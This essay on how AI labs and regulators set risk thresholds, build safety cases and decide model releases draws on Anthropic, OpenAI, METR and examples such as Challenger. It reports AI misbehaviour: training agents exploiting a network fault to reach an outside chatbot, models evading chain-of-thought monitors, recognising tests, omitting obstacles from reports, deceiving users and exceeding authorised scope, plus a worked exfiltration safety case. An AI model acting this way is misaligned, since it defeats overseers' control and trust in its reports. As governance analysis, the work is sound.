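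At each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its own filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for the first threshold, but does not commit to following all its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

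OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds at two levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, alongside the newer document for regulators.

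Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets lower "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches them. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lets them choose their own thresholds. But it requires them to define measurable levels of risk, include a safety margin and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable.

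| Framework | What triggers a response | Margin for error | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Four thresholds of capability or use | No fixed size | Planned safeguards and a published risk report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability | Sometimes treats a model as past a threshold if it can't rule this out | No deployment at High without sufficient safeguards, which Critical also requires during development |
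| Google DeepMind, as of 2025 | Critical capability levels | Lower alert thresholds | Internal councils review a response plan |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers that each company defines | Compulsory, but each company chooses the size | The company proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable |

In every row, the company that built the model makes the judgement, at least at first. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

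These scores need some care because the researchers work at SaferAI, and their criteria follow a proposal that some of them helped write. They also scored companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. But their complaint about wording is easy to check. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

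California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives developers an odd incentive to promise less, since that lowers their risk of a fine.

### When the standard moves anyway

Under an earlier, stricter version of its policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the company had put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced much of this with a split between company plans and industry-wide recommendations.

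Anthropic defends the change by arguing, as Amodei does against stopping alone, that if a careful developer stopped, less careful ones would carry on. It adds that the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

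Anthropic's argument may be correct, but the old rule was meant to bind the company when stopping became expensive. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it loosened the rule before it had to. In the policy's defence, the company publishes marked-up comparisons of successive versions so outsiders can see what changed. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and its August risk report lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

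Shared thresholds would weaken developers' excuse that they can't stop because their rivals won't. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has suggested that all developers show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the limit or how a developer would pass.

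### Thresholds that no longer separate safe from dangerous

A threshold needs a margin at least as large as the progress a model could make between tests. Suppose that danger begins at a score of 60% on a hacking test, scores rise five points a month, the company tests every three months, and attackers could gain another ten points with better tools. The threshold should then be 35%. But OpenAI's scores on hacking challenges once rose by 49 points in three months. With a jump of that size between tests, the threshold would have to be 1%, which practically any model would reach.

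Evidence often shows only that a model may have crossed a threshold, as with Astra and the Critical level. It is then sensible for a company to assume that the model has crossed it. But if the company has to assume this about every new model, the threshold no longer helps it tell models apart, and safety depends entirely on whether the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has the same problem, despite an unusually detailed definition. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). A doubling in the speed of AI progress also crosses it, if AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two did before. For example, if a year's progress used to equal the gain from a ninefold increase in computing power,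 it would now have to equal the gain from an 81-fold increase.

METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is right at this threshold. The estimate's range was wide, and Anthropic might choose a different baseline from METR's, so careful analysts could disagree about whether AI has crossed the threshold.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that a more capable model couldn't score noticeably higher. A low score on a hard test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a near-perfect score on an easier test gives little indication of how much more the model could do.

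### Asking the staff instead

Anthropic ran into this problem in its February 2026 risk report. It had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, but the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the conclusion therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

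The survey's most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. That answer covered both a 49% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, so even if every respondent had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low.

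Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had a different threshold in mind or had become more doubtful on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of these conversations. Even without pressure, the procedure is a problem because the follow-up could only lower the estimate. Nobody would have contacted employees who had misread the question in the reassuring direction.

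Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) considered this a significant flaw in how Anthropic had presented the evidence and expected the company to correct it. METR also criticised the survey's framing because one table contained questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

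METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable, but evidence from public use exists only after a release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release the next model.

Anthropic used a survey again for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic presented the results alongside task-based tests and examples of work in which the model fell short of the company's researchers. As of August, the company still judged that the threshold for automated research had not been met, but SiliconANGLE quoted it as "less confident in this assessment" because its best internal benchmarks were becoming less useful as the models improved.

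Staff opinion has some value because people who use a model every day notice failures that no benchmark covers. It would be more useful if Anthropic asked more people and let them give any percentage, as METR recommends, and recorded their first answers. METR also recommends neutral wording and measures such as how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient.

### What a safety case contains

If no test can settle whether a system is safe, its developer has to combine several weaker pieces of evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

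A small safety case, with invented figures, might claim that an AI model used inside a company will not copy its own weights to the internet unnoticed. The argument is that a copy would have to get past both the network controls and a monitoring system. As evidence, the company reports that a red team tried to get through the controls 300 times and failed every time, and that the monitor detected 97 of 100 staged attempts.

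By the rule of three, the controls let through fewer than one attempt in 100, at 95% confidence. The monitor missed 3% of attempts, but with only 100 trials the true figure could be about 8%. If the two fail independently, fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed unnoticed:

0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008

A reviewer can now challenge the argument. The red team may have missed a method that the model would find, or one fault could disable both the controls and the monitor. The claim also covers only unnoticed copying, so it would still hold if someone noticed an attempt but failed to stop it.

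An example of that last gap occurred at OpenAI on September 20, 2026, when agents in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. The incident would have counted as a success in a safety case that measured only detection.

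Stelling and colleagues list three common arguments in safety cases for frontier AI: the model cannot cause a given harm, safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops holding as models become more capable. The developer must then rely more on safeguards and on the model's character, which are harder to test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how complicated a real argument becomes. Its section on misaligned AI contains eight main claims, several of which have their own supporting claims. One main claim is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It is supported by four claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and an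 alignment assessment.

Four weaker claims can add up to a strong one if they don't overlap much. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds of hidden misalignment, and the evidence for each claim divides those odds by three. If the four lines of evidence are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of 1.2%. If all four share a blind spot, such as failing to detect a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, together they may be worth no more than one, which leaves a probability of 25%. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment, which could help find mistakes in the reasoning but is hardly an independent opinion.

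Risk levels described in words are also open to interpretation. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Without numbers attached to these terms, a reader can't tell how large the correction was.

A safety case can also describe a safeguard that is not fully in use. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that these chats lacked the filters over 11 months, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. Testing how well a filter works would not have revealed that it was switched off. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for disclosing problems it could have kept quiet.

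### OpenAI's guidelines and review stages

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training during a pause that followed the incident with the outside chatbot. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a goal.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines are meant to build disagreement into the process, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary by 卜 (Bu). Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for weaknesses in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a "dissent report". The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, and any one of them can stop the training run.

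Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder to approve a dangerous run. If three reviewers each have a 70% chance of spotting a serious flaw, and they judge independently, at least one will spot it 97% of the time. But these reviewers work for the same company and want the same model to succeed, so their judgements are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI proposes to include safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run, and to give its internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the evidence.

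Some of the rules need no fresh judgement. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. If someone discovers a new fault that could invalidate the safety case, the company must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. These are among the best uses of limits set in advance, because nobody has to argue for stopping while a run is going well.

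In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach to a model's whole life, with a safety review before each new stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

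OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without internet access and can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order. Internal deployment is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, employees' messages and the company's source code. OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient, but the published stages include no numerical standard for judging whether it is sufficient.

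### Whether a safety case can lend approval to danger

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes letting AI development continue until a company fails to convince auditors that its next model is safe. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies would carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

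Westover also thinks a rule about deployment comes too late. A foreign agency can steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, before the company deploys anything. Rivals also have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop at some future point, but slowing down now would show them that the company is serious. Westover would prefer simple limits, such as a ban on using any model in AI research until six months after its creation, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

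A safety case can become a mere stamp of approval. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. It also found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for over 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they already held.

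Defenders of safety cases can reply that simple limits need judgement too. Someone has to choose six months over three and eventually decide that it is safe to lift the limit, which will require an argument much like a safety case. OpenAI's guidelines also partly address the complaint about timing, since they apply before training continues. And if the burden of proof lies with the company, the lack of a compelling case is a reason to stop. On this view, Westover is objecting to reviewers who would approve a weak case, and the solution is to find better reviewers.

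METR's review of Anthropic's report gives some support to both sides. METR found the argument inadequate and exposed a miscounted answer, and it could do so only because Anthropic had written down its reasoning and evidence. But the review appeared in May, months after the model's release, and METR had no power to stop anything. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication. It removed nothing, but METR wants to end the veto.

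Westover seems right about the present. Until outside reviewers see a safety case before the decision and can block that decision, a fixed limit is more dependable. Safety cases are still worth requiring alongside the limit, provided that a weak one can justify tightening it and a persuasive one can't yet justify removing it.

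## Why people make the final judgement, and how well they do it

People have to choose any fixed limit on AI development and eventually decide whether to lift it. Research on prediction mostly contradicts the idea that experienced people judge danger better than formulas do, so that is a weak reason for leaving these decisions to people. There are better reasons, which don't depend on people being good at making them.

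### What an analysis leaves open

An analyst can estimate a risk, but the estimate doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. This is why Paté-Cornell keeps the decision-maker's preferences out of the analysis.

Mixing estimates with preferences can distort a decision even when everyone means well. Suppose the flaw-finding company's analyst believes the severe case has a 1% chance but reports 3% to be safe. The board gives losses three times the weight of gains, so it prefers a staged release to an immediate one when the chance of the severe case is above about 2%. It therefore stages the release, although it would have released immediately had it known the analyst's real estimate. The analyst and the board each added a margin for caution without knowing about the other's.

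The separation is never complete. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide how strong the evidence has to be, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. An analyst who counts only deaths, or looks only 12 months ahead, has also made a choice about values. Paté-Cornell's rule is still worth trying to follow, because a board can question the choices an analyst writes down.

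Someone also has to judge whether the analysis is good enough to use. A company can hire a second team to check the first and a third to check the second, but eventually someone has to stop checking and act. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven calls this step "managerial review and judgement". Aven expects managers to allow for how much knowledge a probability is based on, and to consider what the analysts left out.

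The remaining reason for people to make the final judgement is that somebody must answer for the result. Shareholders can dismiss an executive, a court can question one, and voters can remove a minister. This gives decision-makers a reason to take care and the people exposed to the risk someone to hold responsible. The argument gets weaker as the possible disaster gets larger, because a bankrupt company cannot compensate a country, and nobody would be left to hold decision-makers responsible after human extinction.

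### Decisions informed by risk figures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has turned these reasons into a working rule. It stopped relying on the Reactor Safety Study's overall figure in 1979, then took two decades to settle what role such figures should have. In a 1999 policy paper, it rejected "risk-based" decisions, which depend solely on the numerical results, in favour of "risk-informed" decisions, which also consider other factors.

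The commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, shows how this works. If a plant's owner wants permission to keep a backup generator out of service for longer during repairs, the owner calculates how much the change would increase the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The commission's staff will generally consider an increase of less than one in a million. They will consider one of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total risk is below one in 10,000, and they normally won't consider anything larger.

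A small enough increase in calculated risk does not guarantee approval. The change must also comply with existing regulations, preserve several independent layers of protection and leave adequate safety margins, and the owner must monitor its effects. These conditions guard against errors in the calculation. If the analyst overlooked a fault that disables two systems at once, the true increase may be far above one in a million, but the plant still has its other layers of protection.

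An AI company could copy this structure by requiring both a calculated risk below a set limit and two independent ways of shutting the model down before any release. Managers might use the "other factors" to justify the answer they wanted. The guide makes this harder by treating the calculated risk as a separate condition, so a good impression of the plant does not normally make up for a risk above the limit. If a company relies on one holistic judgement instead, reassuring impressions can outweigh a worrying result.

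### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a student would fail a course or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but perhaps one study.

William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies in 2000 and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with the rest close to ties. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, perhaps because a vivid impression distracted them from duller facts.

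Experts' inconsistency explains part of the result. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the diagnoses of 29 psychologists, so that each formula weighed a patient's test scores as that psychologist usually did. The formulas tended to be more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. They used the same expertise but applied it the same way to every patient.

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. However, people find such exceptions too often. In a 2018 study of 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants, the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner. An executive who sets aside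 a risk model because a release seems special may be making the same mistake.

Most of the formulas in these studies were based on many past cases with known outcomes. AI catastrophes have no such record, but that only partly justifies relying on expert judgement instead. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that formulas often beat experts even when they give every relevant factor the same weight, which requires no data on past outcomes. Experts would still have to choose the factors, but a board could then score every new model on the same ten questions and add up the points. This would at least make its decisions consistent, though nobody could check in advance that the questions would catch an unprecedented disaster.

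### People working with AI

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding an AI system helped when people were better than the system, but adding people made the results worse when the system was better.

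To see how this happens, suppose an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100. A person overrules it 15 times, correcting five mistakes and changing ten right answers to wrong ones. Together they get 85 cases right, five fewer than the AI alone, but the person will probably remember the five corrections.

Those experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them are now very old. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses. Doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored barely higher than those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial of treatment decisions with 92 doctors, however, GPT-4 improved the doctors' scores to about the level it reached alone.

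The best results may come from dividing the work between people and software in advance. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted breast scans by risk, and most were read by one radiologist instead of two. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this arrangement found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial did not test the software alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

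AI systems have improved greatly since these trials, and now forecast ordinary events about as well as professionals. A board that adjusts such forecasts by intuition will therefore often make them worse. It would do better to decide in advance which questions to leave to the AI system, and what kind of evidence would justify overruling it.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, NASA held a conference call with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the Shuttle's booster rockets. The forecast for the next morning's launch was much colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a Shuttle had flown. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings, and the company recommended against launching below that temperature.

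NASA's managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer in private. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed, without the engineers who had raised the alarm, to recommend the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. The NASA officials with final authority over the launch had not heard about the dispute.

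The evidence was better than the discussion of it. On the call, people concentrated on the flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather and showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. Of 20 flights at 66°F or above, three had O-ring damage. All four of the colder flights had it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

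(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated in 1989 that the data available before the launch implied at least a 13% chance of catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F. This fits Meehl's findings, since a simple calculation would have been more useful than an hour of argument. But the engineers had also reached the right answer by judgement. The procedure failed because it let managers with a reason to launch set that answer aside.

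The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. Engineers also testified that they were used to having to prove a launch was safe, but that NASA seemed to want proof that this one was unsafe. In 1996 the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that managers had seen O-ring damage on so many successful flights that they had come to regard it as normal, and that they did not knowingly trade safety for the schedule. If Vaughan is right, removing the conflict of interest would not have been enough, because people with no stake in the launch could also have come to see the damage as normal.

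AI companies face both problems. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make the risks more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei's own company was winning that race while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, while OpenAI says that the team remains. Vaughan's problem arises because every incident that does little damage makes the next one look more ordinary.

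### Predicting and choosing

Defenders of human judgement can rightly reply that this research is about prediction, while the final decision is about which goals to pursue and which risks to accept for them. Meehl's formulas could estimate how likely a prisoner was to reoffend, but not whether a 20% chance of reoffending justified another year in prison. Likewise, no record of past forecasts can show whether a 2% chance of disaster is worth taking.

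Value judgements make up less of the decision to release an AI model than they seem to, because most of what people argue about beforehand is factual, such as whether attackers will get past the safeguards or a rival will catch up. The Thiokol managers who supported launching the space shuttle Challenger got the facts wrong, then described the result as a management decision. They did not knowingly accept a 13% risk of losing the crew. Judging whether an analysis is good enough also involves predicting whether its errors are small enough not to matter, and people can be as overconfident about that as about anything else.

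People are not very consistent about what they want either. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When they said that one programme would certainly save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they said instead that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22% preferred it. A board could therefore accept or reject the same release depending on how someone describes its risks.

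People can also choose goals without deciding every case. A board could agree on a risk threshold in January and apply it to every model for the rest of the year. The reply supports letting people set the threshold, but gives much less support to letting them reconsider it whenever a launch is close.

### Handing more of the decision to AI

If people predict poorly and apply their values inconsistently, they could give more of the decision to AI systems. One argument for this is speed. In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work after its agents reached an outside chatbot. If escaped agents doubled the number of machines they controlled every ten minutes, they would go from one machine to about 33,000 in that time. An AI monitor with the authority to halt a run could act within seconds. An AI system could also read millions of lines of test records that no board will read,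 and apply one standard to every model.

According to Paté-Cornell, an algorithm should be used in risk management only if its attitude to risk matches the decision-maker's. Her approach represents that attitude as a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome, and the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose that the severe case has a 4% chance and that an AI adviser simply maximises expected points. With the payoffs used earlier, it recommends immediate release, which scores 69.6 points against 60.8 for a staged release. For the board that gives losses triple weight, the scores are 29.6 and 52.8, so the board should stage the release. The adviser calculated correctly, but its recommendation is wrong for that board. The board can notice and correct this only if the system's preferences are transparent and adjustable.

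Nobody can yet inspect a frontier model's preferences this well. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for two models that OpenAI released in November. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Both new models were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew of when reporting on their work. A board that relied on such a model for advice might never learn of those obstacles. If the adviser belonged to the same family as the model under review, the two could also share blind spots.

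A person who is in charge only in name also risks taking the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An official who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day, with no time to examine any of them, is in this position.

For now, it is reasonable to let AI systems halt work but not approve it, because people can reverse a needless halt in an hour, while the harm from a wrong approval may be permanent. The power to halt work also needs limits. Frequent false alarms would tempt engineers to switch the monitoring system off, and a badly misaligned monitor could halt the training of the model meant to replace it. The case for giving AI systems more authority will strengthen as they become better at prediction and easier to inspect, but people would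 still have to choose how much risk to accept and take responsibility for that choice.

### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made such a judgement in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, the day it published its guidelines on safety cases for training, it confirmed that it would not do so, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the confirmation followed an article in the *Wall Street Journal*.

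Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) also describes internal tests that raised concerns about whether the model stayed within authorised limits and reported its actions accurately. These faults are worse together because a user who receives an inaccurate report is less likely to notice that an agent has exceeded its instructions.

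OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A good result for one version evidently did not guarantee an acceptable result for the next.

Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders should have made the final decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. The procedure does not show what the group recommended or whether the leaders agreed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it. He also pointed out that the company had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation.

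The stated standard was therefore a "bar" of unknown height. A checkable standard might be that the model exceeds its authority in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. By the rule of three, OpenAI could show this with 95% confidence by running 3,000 representative tasks without a violation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, another academic quoted by the Science Media Centre, compared the decision to a carmaker's refusal to sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. He thought OpenAI was plainly right, but added that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Regulators publish the standards that a car's brakes must meet, but a published standard of that kind is missing here.

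Fifty days later, on November 17, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles. This may be consistent with the September decision, since omitting an obstacle could be much milder than whatever GPT-6.1 Astra did. But the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, which was released, rather than the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. To check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders would need to know what the standard was and how both models scored against it.

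On the evidence given, withholding the model was the right decision, and it shows that a company can stop shortly before a launch. It is weaker evidence that companies will put safety ahead of profit, because releasing an agent known to deceive its users and exceed its instructions would also have been a commercial risk two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A harder test would be whether a company withholds a model that is safe enough to satisfy its customers but too dangerous to other people.

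### Who should hold the decision

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry cannot restrain itself. He says Amodei's moral concerns cannot be aligned with his self-interest and have not been strong enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both can be true, because a company may make real sacrifices but not the one that would make it lose the race. Outsiders can't easily tell how large a sacrifice the danger required.

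Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases as well as internal training and deployment. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but replies that contested judgement calls seem unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment. He sees many huge problems with government control but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

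They disagree less than it first appears, because a decision can be contested without being arbitrary or secret. Judges, for example, publish their reasons for rulings that many lawyers think are wrong. A good process can make officials disclose their evidence, apply the same test to every company and hear an appeal, even though it cannot make experts agree about a model that nobody fully understands. The decision to withhold a model had almost the opposite problem, since the experts quoted approved of it but could see little of what it was based on.

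Lifland's point still matters for how legislators write the law. If the government could block a model only when the evidence was beyond dispute, it would almost never block one, and a company could challenge every contested decision as arbitrary. The law would have to let officials act on disputed evidence, provided they explained their reasons.

Governments have conflicts of interest too. They want to stay ahead of rival states, and the same body may both promote and regulate a technology, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. This is a reason to divide the power to decide. A company should always be free to stop by itself, but the riskiest steps should also need approval from someone who does not profit from them. Each additional veto can block more safe releases. If any one of three reviewers can block a release, and each independently objects to 10% of safe releases,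 together they will block about 27% of them. That would be too many for ordinary product updates, but it may be acceptable for a model that could take over much of the internet, because the company can run more tests and apply again.

### A procedure for the final decision

A company or regulator could adopt the following steps now. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on AI releases, but researchers have tested most of its parts elsewhere.

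1. Before any discussion, each decision-maker privately writes down a probability for each main danger and a recommendation. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students answered factual questions, and those who saw one another's estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. Discussion is still worth having afterwards, as the Great Barrier Reef study found, because people can then exchange reasons as well as numbers.

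2. The chair asks someone to argue against the release, and gives that person time and full access to the evidence. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply received an expert's recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people thought more carefully when the dissenter really disagreed than when someone was playing a part. The chair should therefore choose a person who has real doubts, as Thiokol could easily have done.

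3. The group writes down its reasons before acting, including the best reasons against its choice. In experiments by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff in 1980, people judged their own reliability better after listing reasons why they might be wrong. Listing only supporting reasons did not help. Paté-Cornell adds that anyone who chooses to ignore a rare but grave event should do so explicitly. The timing matters, because people who have to justify themselves after committing to a choice mostly defend it, as Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded from a review of research on accountability in 1999.

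4. The group specifies what would reverse the decision. OpenAI's promise to reassess safeguards "if new evidence emerges" is a start, but it leaves open what evidence would be enough. A better condition for a withheld model would be 3,000 clean tasks, and for a released one, a single confirmed case of an agent hiding an unauthorised action. In a 1992 laboratory study, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less money into a failing project when they had set a minimum target in advance.

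5. Outside reviewers examine the evidence before the decision and can publish their objections. The best evidence on how to appoint them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to receive randomly assigned auditors, paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

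6. Someone scores the estimates later. American weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, give well-calibrated probabilities, as Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in the 1970s. The scorer should assess the written reasons as well as the result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision as worse when they learned that the patient had died.

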